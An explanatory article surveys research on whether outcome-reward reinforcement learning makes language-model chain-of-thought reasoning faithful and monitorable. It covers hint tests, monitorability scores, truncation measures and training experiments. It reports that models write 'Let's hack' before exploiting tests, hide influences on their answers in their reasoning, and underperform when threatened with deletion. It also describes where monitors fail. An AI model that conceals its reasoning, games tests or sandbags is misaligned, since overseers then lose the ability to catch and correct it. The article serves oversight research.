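# Can reinforcement learning make language model reasoning more transparent, and why do the gains level off?

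## What would it mean for a model's reasoning to be transparent?

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its final answer. To solve an arithmetic word problem, for example, a model might write down what each quantity stands for, multiply, and check the result before stating it. Since 2024, AI developers have trained many of their strongest models to write such text at length, with the aim of getting better answers. They use reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a model attempts a task, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to produce whatever earned a high one. Because the text is mostly in ordinary language, the people who oversee these models would like to read it as an account of how the model reached its answer. It is still unclear how far they can, and whether the training that improves the answers also improves the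 account.

### Where the text comes from

The practice began as a prompting technique. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) defined a chain of thought as "a coherent series of intermediate reasoning steps that lead to the final answer". A large enough model would write one without retraining if the prompt included a few worked examples in that style. This helps partly because a model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, so writing out intermediate steps lets it do more computation on problems that need more steps.

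Newer "reasoning models" are trained to write out their reasoning before answering, usually through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on open methods for training language models. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model trained to predict what human raters prefer. RLVR instead uses a simple program that checks the answer, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests. This is called an outcome reward because it depends only on the final answer, not on the reasoning.

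*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the procedure. The researchers gave a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero mathematics, coding and logic questions and told it to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The model attempted each question 16 times. It earned rewards for correct answers and for using the tags properly, with equal weight on each. The reward did not depend on what the model wrote between the reasoning tags.

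DeepSeek trained the model on these rewards using GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced. GRPO compares each attempt with the group of attempts at the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. For example, if 4 of 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm makes attempts with positive scores more probable and the others less probable, in small steps, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of the model. If all 16 attempts earn the same reward, they all score 0, and the rewards for that question don't change the model.

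An outcome reward gives every token in an attempt the same score, so it doesn't distinguish the sentences that led to the answer from those that only came before it. If the attempt succeeds, a decisive step, a digression and a false start all become more probable.

Reinforcement learning raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's reasoning grew longer and included more checking and more second attempts, but it was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. For the later model, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language and accepted a slight loss of performance.

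### Faithfulness, monitorability and legibility

People who ask for "transparent" reasoning may want it to be faithful, monitorable or legible. Faithfulness is how accurately the chain of thought reflects the computation that produced the answer. As Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, researchers cannot yet interpret that computation as a process of reasoning, so no one can measure faithfulness directly. Monitorability is how well a reader, either a person or another model, can use the chain of thought to detect a given property of the model's behaviour, such as cheating on a test. A result holds only for that reader and that property. Legibility is how easily a person or another model can understand the text. It is the least demanding of the three, since a text can be easy to follow even if its reasoning is confused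 or has no bearing on the answer.

An invented case shows how they differ. A city office asks a model to choose between two firms for a bridge repair. A note in the file mentions that firm B's owner is the office head's brother, and the model picks firm B because of that note. An overseer wants to catch decisions based on family ties.

Suppose the chain of thought clearly discusses price, schedule and safety record but never mentions the brother. It is legible but unfaithful, and the overseer learns nothing about the favour. Suppose instead that the model writes down the family tie and does decide by it, but writes in a dense shorthand of abbreviations and three languages. This text is faithful but illegible, and an overseer who can't decode it also misses the favour. In a third case, the model writes that the owner, being the brother of the head of the office, must know the site well, and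 that this local knowledge is worth the higher price. The explanation is false because local knowledge played no part in the choice, but the overseer sees the brother mentioned and correctly flags the decision. If this happens reliably over many such files, favouritism in this model is monitorable even though its explanations are unfaithful.

Real experiments show similar gaps. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, gave a model factual questions with a false claim that an expert endorsed a particular wrong option. A second model, acting as monitor, correctly sorted all 22 cases by whether the answer had changed, but so did a rule that used only the final answer. The monitor's perfect score therefore doesn't show whether the reasoning was faithful. Seven attempts to locate the false claim's effect in a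 compact site inside the network also failed.

In the same paper's other study, a jury of three models judged analyses of security flaws in computer code. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, but gave the right verdict on only 42% of one model's analyses. Always guessing the most common verdict would have scored 53%. In one case the jury accepted a coherent explanation of a memory overflow that two human reviewers rejected as technically wrong. The problem there was the jury's competence, which more faithful text would not have improved. The samples are small (22 and 59 cases), and Li and colleagues acknowledge that stronger monitors may do better on code. Regardless of the numbers, a study that measures one of these properties has not measured the others.

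### Why overseers want to read it

The best-known case for reading chains of thought is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by some forty researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. It starts from the fact that advanced AI systems are opaque, and that many of their risks would be easier to handle if developers could see what the systems were doing. A chain of thought offers a partial view in human language. An automated monitor can read it and flag suspicious cases, and the developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer one or send it for closer review.

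Reading a model's reasoning already helps detect misbehaviour some of the time. Models have written "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before exploiting a flaw in a test or sabotaging a task, and a monitor that reads such lines can catch more of this behaviour than one that sees only the model's actions. The reasoning can also show a developer that a model had memorised the answer to a test question or recognised that it was being tested. In either case, the test result is a poor guide to how the model behaves in ordinary use.

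Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect the incriminating part of a model's reasoning to appear in its text. The first and much stronger reason is necessity. Nearly all leading models are transformers, a type of network that passes information through a fixed number of layers for each token. A long enough series of dependent steps will not fit in one pass, so the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as a person uses scratch paper. The second is propensity, meaning that models often write out their reasoning even when they could manage without it. This is weaker support because a model that doesn't need the text can leave things out of it. But even necessity guarantees only that some of the working appears in the text. The part an overseer cares about may be missing, or written in a form no one can understand.

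This is why the paper's subtitle includes the word "fragile". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, made a similar argument in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). It said developers should measure monitorability and consider it when they decide what to deploy, since technical and commercial pressures could end the opportunity to monitor models' chains of thought.

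### The first tests

Doubts about whether a model's written reasoning can be trusted are older than reasoning models. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts containing worked examples that were biased towards a particular answer. The models' answers followed the bias, but their chains of thought gave other explanations and never mentioned it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) summarises the study this way and notes that the prompts were designed to mislead. The result shows that a plausible explanation can omit the real cause of an answer, but not how often this happens with ordinary questions.

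Lanham's team, most of them at Anthropic, went after ordinary questions. They took a model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) that had been through RLHF, had it write chains of thought for eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and then interfered with the text in four ways:

- They cut the reasoning short and asked for an answer at once.
- They put a mistake into one sentence and let the model carry on from there.
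- They had another model reword the reasoning.
- They replaced all of it with dots.

If the model reaches the same answer from a truncated chain of thought, the missing part probably did not produce the answer. By this test, the reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions. On the easiest of those sets, the model scored 96% with or without a chain of thought, so reasoning had little room to improve accuracy. Inserting mistakes into the chain of thought gave a similar ranking of tasks.

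The other two interventions gave more encouraging results. Extra tokens did not improve accuracy when they were dots instead of words, so the benefit was not coming from hidden computation during those tokens. Rewording the reasoning barely changed accuracy, which is evidence against a secret code in the phrasing. When this model relied on its chain of thought, it seems to have relied on the ordinary meaning of the words.

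On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 175 billion parameters relied less on its written reasoning than one with 13 billion, as measured by how often reasoning changed the answer. On addition problems, where the researchers could set the difficulty, models relied less on the text when they were larger and when the sums were easier. The likely explanation is that a more capable model already has the answer and writes the reasoning anyway. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) objected that all of these results came from a single family of models. Such tests can detect whether a model used the text, but, as Lanham and colleagues acknowledge, an answer that stays the same when the text is cut may still have come from the reasoning the text describes, carried out internally.

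### The hope

Lanham's team suggested that other training schemes might do better than RLHF, and there is a decent argument that outcome rewards should. RLHF rewards text that pleases people, so a model's chain of thought is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as its other text. An outcome reward removes that pressure. Korbak and colleagues compare reasoning text under such training to the network's internal activations, since training shapes both only through their contribution to a good answer. Writing down something unflattering then doesn't reduce the model's reward. If written reasoning also helps the model get more answers right, training should make its answers depend more on that reasoning. And since the model learned to write from human text, its reasoning should mostly remain readable to people. On this view, rewarding a model for using its reasoning well might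 also lead it to show that reasoning honestly, even if the reward doesn't target honesty.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) tests what it describes as a common assumption, that chains of thought from RLVR reliably represent how the model gets to its answer. The framing in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) helps show why this could be wrong. Training shapes the chain of thought to help produce an output that earns a reward, while a monitor uses it to predict some property of that output. The chain of thought is useful to the monitor only if it contains the information the monitor needs, in a form the monitor can use, and an outcome reward doesn't require either.

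Early experiments give this hope mixed support. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), titled after the idea that readable reasoning comes free with RLVR, found that the gains depend strongly on the training data. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), reports that models trained on outcomes alone are better at acknowledging planted cues than models also rewarded for their reasoning, but that the outcome-trained models' faithfulness levels off well before it is complete.

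## How is transparency measured?

No one can measure faithfulness directly, so researchers change one thing and see what else changes. They plant a cue in the question, cut or rewrite the reasoning, or hide the question from a reader and check what the reader can learn from the reasoning alone. These tests measure different properties, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### The hint test

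The usual test of faithfulness plants a known influence in the prompt and checks whether the model mentions it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, set out the procedure before criticising it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, for example C.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B."
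3. Keep the question only if the answer moves to B.
4. Check whether the chain of thought from the second attempt mentions the cue.

The score is the share of kept cases in which the model verbalises the cue, meaning it states in its chain of thought that the cue was a factor in its answer. If the model switches its answer on 50 of 200 questions and mentions the professor in 15 of those 50, the score is 30%. The score excludes the other 150 questions because there is no evidence that the cue affected those answers.

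Other cues include metadata containing the answer, grading code, and a message saying that the model has gained unauthorised access to the solution. *CRoS* (2026) uses only questions that the model gets right without the cue, and its cues always point to wrong answers, so a switch to the hinted answer is more likely to come from the cue than from an error the model would have made anyway. The questions are also open-ended, so the model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance.

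The score from the last step depends heavily on what counts as a mention. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored 10,276 cases in three ways. In each case, one of twelve open-weight models (models anyone can download) had switched to the hinted answer. A keyword search rated 74.4% of the cases faithful. When a panel of three models also read the cases that the search had missed, the figure rose to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, rated 69.7% faithful.

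For cues that appeal to an expert, the panel method gave 97% and Sonnet 54%. The companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026), lists the search patterns, which help explain the gap. Any phrase like "professor suggests" counts as an acknowledgment, so a model passes if it writes that the professor suggests B and then argues for B on other grounds. The method also changes which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with the panel and seventh with Sonnet. DeepSeek-R1 scored 95% with the panel and 75% with Sonnet, but 39% in an earlier study, cited by Young, that used different prompts and another version of the model. Comparisons within one study are therefore much safer than comparisons between studies.

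Model judges also make mistakes. The judge that Zaman and Srivastava used agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, but this overstates how well it detected mentions, which were rare in their data. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Their conclusions held when they repeated their main comparisons on chains of thought that contained no hint words.

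Their larger objection is that omitting something differs from misreporting it, and any short explanation of a large computation has to omit a lot. To test whether chains of thought that fail the hint test still affect the answer, they replaced them with dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. They also gave models the original question without the hint, along with reasoning written when the hint was present. The hinted answer became more probable even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint, so at least part of the hint's effect had passed through the text.

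Repeated sampling gave a more mixed result. In 16 attempts, one small model, Gemma 3 4B, had an almost 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once, but two others stayed below 50%. When the cue was a line of metadata or a mark beside an option, more attempts barely raised the chance that any of the three would mention it.

This is a good argument about faithfulness but a weaker one about oversight. An overseer normally reads the one chain of thought that came with the answer, not the best of 16. An overseer would also want to catch text that steers a model towards a planted answer without mentioning that it was planted.

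A hint test covers only the influences researchers thought to plant, however they score it. A model that reliably mentions a planted hint may never mention a habit it picked up in training, and the test would not detect this. The score also covers only the questions on which the model switched answers. Two models, or one model before and after training, may switch on different questions, so a difference in their scores may partly reflect the questions.

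### Counting false alarms

A hint test counts the mentions a judge finds but doesn't penalise the judge for reporting mentions that aren't there, so a judge that always answered "yes" would give every model 100%. Measures of monitorability avoid this by counting both missed cases and false alarms. The true positive rate is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor does not flag.

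Multiplying the two rates gives g-mean², the square of their geometric mean. A monitor with rates of 0.8 and 0.9 scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything or flags nothing scores 0, because one of its rates is 1 and the other is 0. Plain accuracy would be misleading because if only 5 answers in 100 followed the cue, a monitor that flagged nothing would be right 95% of the time.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift*, which credits the measure to Guan and colleagues (2025), also corrects for hinted answers the model would have given without the cue. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 80% of attempts with the cue and in 20% without it. The cue then accounts for 60 of those 80 points, or 75% of the matching answers, so even a perfect monitor should flag only 75% of them. If a monitor flags 60% of them, its corrected true positive rate is 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 0.8.

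The true negative rate is the geometric mean of two rates, one for attempts without the cue and one for attempts where the model had the cue but didn't follow it. If both rates are 0.9, the score is again 0.72. The study averages the scores over questions and leaves out any test set where the cue shifts answers by less than 5%.

The monitor in this study has an easier task than a real overseer because its instructions include the hint. It only has to decide whether a known cue influenced the answer, whereas someone watching for misbehaviour usually doesn't know what to look for. The scores also depend on which model does the monitoring. A second model's scores correlated with the first monitor's at 0.88 or higher on four sets of questions, but at only 0.62 on code.

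A high g-mean² also doesn't show how much the chain of thought contributed, since a monitor may be able to guess the behaviour from the answer alone. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, want developers to also report "uplift", which is how much better a monitor does with the chain of thought than with only the model's actions.

### Cutting the reasoning short

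The tests described so far compare text with a planted cue. Another approach is to test whether the answer depends on the text at all. Yu and colleagues turned the truncation test that Lanham's team used into a graded score, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR).

They cut the chain of thought after each token and make the model answer at once. Let pₖ be the probability that the model gives its eventual answer after the first k tokens, and pₙ the probability after all n of them. Then:

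CIR = (1/n) × [JS(p₁, pₙ) + JS(p₂, pₙ) + … + JS(pₙ, pₙ)]

JS stands for Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. Each distribution here has two outcomes, the eventual answer and anything else. The divergence is the mean of the two distributions' distances from their average. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

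The table works through two invented chains of thought, each cut after whole steps instead of tokens to keep the sums short.

| Text kept | Chain A: probability of the answer | Chain A: divergence | Chain B: probability of the answer | Chain B: divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 0.001 |
| Steps 1–2 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.94 | under 0.001 |
| Steps 1–3 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0 |
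| Steps 1–4 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| **CIR (average)** | | **0.21** | | **under 0.001** |

Both models assign the same final confidence to their answers. In chain A, confidence builds as the text goes on, while in chain B it reaches its final level almost at the start and the remaining steps don't change it.

Because CIR is an average over steps, a low value can mean either that the model ignored its reasoning or that it reasoned first and then checked at length. If the model in chain A added four steps of checking while the probability stayed at 0.95, the total divergence would stay the same, but the average would fall by half, to about 0.11.

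A high CIR shows that the answer depends on the text, but not that anyone could follow it. Yu and colleagues point out that an answer can depend strongly on steps that are vague or leave out the important part.

### Reading the reasoning without the question

To cover that gap, they pair CIR with a second score, the sufficiency of reasoning (SR). They delete the answer wherever it appears in the chain of thought and ask another model, the verifier, to follow the remaining reasoning and report the answer it leads to. The verifier does this twice, once with the original question and once without it. SR is 1 if the verifier's two answers match and 0 if they differ, and the score for a task is the average over many chains of thought.

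Suppose the question is when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:10 and takes 95 minutes. One model writes that 14:10 plus 60 minutes is 15:10, and that another 35 minutes gives the arrival time. The verifier gets 15:45 with or without the question, so SR is 1. Another model writes only to add the travel time to the departure time. The verifier can do that sum only if it sees the question, which contains both numbers, so SR is 0.

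A model could get around this by copying the question into its reasoning. If the second model had first written that the train leaves at 14:10 and takes 95 minutes, it would have scored 1 without doing any of the work. Yu and colleagues therefore added a stricter variant that also removes paraphrases of the question before the verifier reads the text. They tracked CIR and SR through RLVR on 40 tasks and also tried both as rewards.

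Even so, SR can be high for text that the model did not use to reach its answer. A model that has memorised the arrival time and then writes out tidy sums gets the maximum score. The measure is also permissive, as the paper says, because the verifier may reach the right answer even if some necessary steps are missing. A low SR is therefore better evidence of poor reasoning text than a high SR is of good text. The choice of verifier seems to matter little, since changes in SR measured with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini correlated at 0.97, although both models come from OpenAI and may share weaknesses.

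It takes less work to have a model grade the chain of thought as written. Emmons and colleagues did this for legibility and for coverage, which is whether the text contains the reasoning a reader would need to reach the answer. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, scored above 99% on legibility, and Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored above 99% on coverage. A drop in such scores would be a useful warning that reasoning had become harder to read. But because this method doesn't alter the chain of thought, it can't show whether the model used what it wrote, and a model could score 99% on coverage with a CIR of zero.

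### Changing the conclusion

Reasoning models usually write a long draft, then a separate answer that may include a short explanation. In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested the link between draft and answer by changing the end of the draft. In some cases they added a sentence saying that a different option was correct. In others, they had GPT-4o mini write a plausible argument for that option.

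These draft-to-answer tests give two scores. Draft-answer consistency is how often the final answer matches the draft's new conclusion. Draft reliance is how often the model gives the same answer whether it must answer immediately after the draft or may explain itself first. If the explanation changes the answer, the model made part of its decision after the draft.

One question asked what percentage of people from Tunisia fitted a description in 2018. The draft ended with B, 39%. QwQ-32B also chose B when it had to answer at once, but when it could explain first, it cited a survey, rejected 39% as inconsistent with the data, and chose A, 24%. The model failed on both scores, and an overseer who read only the draft would have wrongly expected it to choose B after explaining.

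On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, average consistency ranged from 20% to 46% across six models. The two models trained with RLVR scored lowest. Developers made one of them, Skywork-OR1, by applying RLVR to another model in the study, so the two can be compared directly. Consistency fell from 41% in the original model to 30% in Skywork-OR1 on GPQA, and from 82% to 50% on a set of factual questions.

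Low consistency shows that the draft's stated conclusion doesn't control the answer, but it doesn't show that the model ignored the rest of the draft. If a draft reasons correctly to C and then abruptly says the answer is B, a sensible reader will distrust the last sentence and answer C. Xiong and colleagues accept that departing from the draft can improve accuracy, but they want drafts that let an overseer predict and control the answer.

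A model can also score high on one measure and low on the other. On GPQA, QwQ-32B had the highest reliance of the six models, 84%, and the lowest consistency, 20%. Its answers rarely depended on whether it could explain itself, and they rarely followed the planted conclusion. The most likely explanation is that it strongly favored its own answers.

### Do the measures agree?

If these tests all measured the same property, their results should correlate. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* compared a prompt-based score (g-mean²) with the two draft-to-answer scores on five sets of questions covering mathematics, code, science, medicine and general facts. The two kinds of score correlated strongly on most tasks for Qwen3-4B. For a smaller model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, they agreed well on competition mathematics but much less consistently on general questions.

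The study concludes that g-mean² is a reasonable stand-in for dependence on the draft in most reasoning tasks. That may be a little generous, because two scores that both rise during training will correlate even if they measure different things. The study also found that models with a higher g-mean² tended to attend more to the prompt and less to their own reasoning while answering. It warns of a "false sense of monitorability", in which a model mentions the hint because it follows the prompt closely, while its answer depends little on the reasoning.

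Agreement was much weaker in other comparisons. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compared three correlational measures of faithfulness with a causal one based on intervention. Across five models and three sets of questions, the average rank correlations were between 0 and about 0.2, so a chain of thought's score on one kind of measure barely predicted its score on the other.

Two tests of when a model reaches its answer can be just as unrelated. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activations to estimate whether it had settled on an answer at each step, and compared this with whether the text had stated the answer yet. The two matched on 61.9% of steps, averaged over nine models and seven sets of problems. This match rate had a correlation of only 0.05 with a measure of how early the model commits to its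 answer. A mismatch isn't necessarily a false report, since a writer may know the answer and hold it back until the end. But when they replaced the text at steps where the internal estimate had stopped changing, accuracy stayed almost the same, which suggests that much of this text didn't help the model reach its answer.

Training offers a harder test of whether two measures capture the same thing, because improving one should improve the other. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models to improve one measure at a time and scored them on the others. Four of the measures build on the four ways Lanham's team interfered with the reasoning text. Training to improve one of these four also improved another in 45 of 72 cases on one set of questions and 51 of 72 on a second.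 If the changes had been random in direction, about 36 of the 72 on each set would have been improvements.

A measure based on the model's weights did better. It makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind a reasoning step and checks whether the answer changes. Training towards this measure improved scores on the measures based on the prompt and text in 24 of 30 cases on the first set of questions and 23 of 25 on the second. The team left out hint tests because it is hard to decide what counts as mentioning a hint.

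Davies and Bearman reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed about their own models up to mid-October 2026, looking for five indicators: outside access to the chain of thought, legibility, faithfulness, a monitor's detection rate and uplift. Each indicator had been reported by at least one company, but no company had reported all five. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" from earlier models. The companies mostly rely on private tests and share no standard method, so outsiders cannot reproduce the results or tell whose models are easier to monitor.

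## How far does rewarding right answers raise transparency?

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used hint tests to see whether training a model on outcome rewards made it more faithful. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* reports that faithfulness rose early in training and then levelled off well short of full disclosure. *Lie to Me* describes the improvement as "modest and plateauing". It also reports how often two released models in the same study mentioned a hint that had changed their answer: 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

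Chen's team planted the hints in questions from two benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects, from undergraduate to professional level. GPQA is harder, with graduate-level science questions that experts wrote so that non-experts would struggle to guess the answers. In *Lie to Me*, the small model OLMo-3-7B-Think answered 80% of the MMLU questions correctly without hints, but only 49% of those from GPQA Diamond, a selection of 198 GPQA questions. For a model like that, a wrong hint on MMLU usually conflicts with the answer it would otherwise give, while on GPQA it may have no better basis for an answer than the hint.

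A gain in faithfulness can look larger or smaller depending on whether people report it in relative or absolute terms. Suppose a model mentions 10 of every 100 hints that change its answer, and training raises this to 15. The relative gain is 50%, but the absolute gain is 5 percentage points, and the model still leaves out 85 hints. If another model goes from 80 to 88, its relative gain is only 10%, but it cuts the number of unmentioned hints from 20 to 12. An overseer should care most about the absolute level, since it determines how many influenced answers don't mention the influence.

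The survey concludes from the plateau that more reinforcement learning won't be enough to make models reliably faithful. That is plausible, but the plateau comes from one set of experiments and could also be due to the questions the researchers trained on. Researchers would have to vary the training data and measure faithfulness throughout training to tell these explanations apart.

### Two models over 800 steps

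*Monitorability as a Free Gift*, a Harvard paper, did this with two small open models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained on text that DeepSeek-R1 wrote. Both models wrote long chains of thought before the experiment, so the results show what RLVR adds to models that already reason in text.

The team trained separate copies of each model on 5,000 mathematics problems, 5,000 coding problems, 3,600 science problems or 5,000 instruction-following tasks, which set requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required phrase. They trained two more copies of each model on mixtures, one with all four kinds of data and one without instruction following. Each run lasted 800 steps of GRPO, with 16 attempts per question. A correct answer earned the main reward, and a properly formatted response earned a tenth as much.

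During training, the researchers measured monitorability with g-mean², which multiplies the monitor's true positive rate by its true negative rate. Most of their tests used hints that pointed to wrong answers, such as a professor's opinion or leaked grading code. They also tested whether models admitted to siding with a user's opinion about a personal dispute, and whether they admitted to underperforming when told that any model showing dangerous knowledge would be deleted.

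In most tests, monitorability rose quickly and then leveled off or fell slightly. The table shows the average gains for the two models, and its last column is the sum of the first two columns.

| Training data | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
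| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 | 0.07 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

These averages come from tests on science, code, medicine and general facts. They leave out the mathematics tests, so the mathematics row shows how training on mathematics affected monitorability in other subjects.

The late gains look small partly because of how the researchers measured them. The early gain is the best score in the first 300 steps minus the starting score, and the late gain is the best score after that minus the early best. For example, if a model starts at 0.30, peaks at 0.45 and then gets no higher than 0.41, its late gain is −0.04, even though 0.41 is still 0.11 above its starting score. A late gain of 0.00 means the model matched its early peak. Because the scores are noisy, the best of several is also likely to be slightly too high, which inflates the early gain and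 shrinks the late one.

Even so, progress probably slowed. Even the run on all four kinds of data, which had the largest late gain, went from gaining 0.05 per hundred steps to gaining less than 0.02. Chance would have to have raised the early peak a lot to explain that drop.

The team credits the full mixture's stronger late gains to its size and variety. Size may matter because a question stops contributing to GRPO once all 16 attempts succeed, so the single-subject runs may have run out of useful questions sooner. If each step used 128 questions, as the batch size suggests, an 800-step run went through a set of 5,000 about 20 times, but through the full mixture of 18,600 only five or six times. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the mixture without instruction following was also large, and its late gain of 0.05 was barely better than that of code alone.

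Rewarding right answers can also make a model harder to monitor, even in the subject it trained on, though the averages hide this. Training Qwen3-4B on science lowered its monitorability slightly on science questions and much more on code and the underperformance test.

### Instruction following as a late addition

Instruction-following data helped most in the early phase, so the team also tried adding it late. They trained each model for 600 steps on the mixture without it, then for another 600 steps on instruction following alone. These are the highest average scores from each approach:

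| Training data | Qwen3-4B | 1.5B DeepSeek distillation |
|---|---|---|
| All except instruction following | 0.542 | 0.420 |
| Instruction following only | 0.603 | 0.388 |
| All four kinds together | 0.633 | 0.500 |
| Instruction following added late | 0.639 | 0.566 |

Adding instruction-following data late raised the peak by about 0.10 for Qwen3-4B and 0.15 for the smaller model, compared with never using it. But those runs lasted 1,200 steps instead of 800, so they had more training and more chances to hit a high score. For Qwen3-4B, adding the data late was no better in practice than mixing it in from the start.

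If the monitor's true positive and true negative rates are equal, the best score, a g-mean² of 0.64, means that it catches 80% of the answers the hint influenced and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. That is a useful monitor, but it had been given the hint.

It isn't clear why these tasks help. The researchers suggest that satisfying explicit constraints teaches a model to tie its reasoning to its output. Skill at following instructions doesn't seem to be enough, because among models that had not trained on such data, the better instruction followers were not reliably more monitorable. The gain may also be partly what the study calls a "false sense of monitorability". A model that has learned to attend to every detail of a prompt may mention a planted hint just because it is in the prompt.

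The experiment also showed that greater ability did not reliably bring greater transparency. Task performance improved throughout most runs, while monitorability often did not. The correlation between the two was positive or negative depending on the model and subject. On mathematics, for instance, more accurate versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model were more monitorable, but more accurate versions of Qwen3-4B were less so. Training the smaller model on instruction following alone made it more monitorable and substantially worse at its tasks.

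### Other training runs

A model can raise its g-mean² by mentioning hints more often. Researchers who instead checked whether the reasoning and the answer agree have mostly found that outcome rewards reduce that agreement. *RFEval* (2026) tests whether a model's reasoning and answer keep to the same position, including after the researchers insert reasoning for a different one. In both model families it compares, supervised fine-tuning (training on worked examples) preserved or slightly improved this agreement, and adding RLVR afterwards consistently reduced it. A model can fail the test by silently correcting a mistake in its reasoning, and it still gets the full outcome reward because the answer is right, even though it doesn't follow from the text.

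*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports a similar decline in models that take images as well as text. Faithfulness, as judged by another model, often fell during reinforcement learning, even on questions without misleading captions. *FaithRL* (2026) found no meaningful gain in faithfulness from ordinary GRPO, but it measures faithfulness by comparing each sentence with a reference solution, which is closer to checking whether the reasoning is correct than whether it reflects what the model did.

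The LessWrong post *Where does hint following and concealment arise* reports a hint test on a single model at every stage of training, with 20 answers sampled for each of 100 questions. The model followed hints most often after supervised fine-tuning, and was also most faithful then. Both measures fell after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. RLVR, the last stage, made the model follow hints less often still but did not meaningfully change how often it concealed them.

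A faithfulness score would not show the improvement in that last result. Suppose a model follows 30 of 100 hints before training and 20 after, and each time conceals half of those it follows. Its faithfulness stays at 50%, but the number of concealed influences drops from 15 to 10. Outcome rewards may sometimes help an overseer by making bad hints less effective, even when they don't make the model more likely to disclose the hints it follows.

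### Comparing released models

Released models are larger than those in most training experiments, and people use them. But developers change many things from one model to the next, so a difference between two models is weaker evidence about any single cause.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same developers, using MMLU questions and seven kinds of cue. When a Stanford professor's supposed opinion changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described its influence 59% of the time. The figure for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base, was 7%. Other cues gave much lower rates:

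| Cue | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini reasoning model | Qwen reasoning model | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 59% | 68% | 47% | 13% |
| Long argument for one option | 34% | 47% | 16% | 2% |
| Black square beside an option | 25% | 35% | 17% | 3% |
| An answer inserted as the model's own | 6% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| "Are you sure?" from the user | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% |

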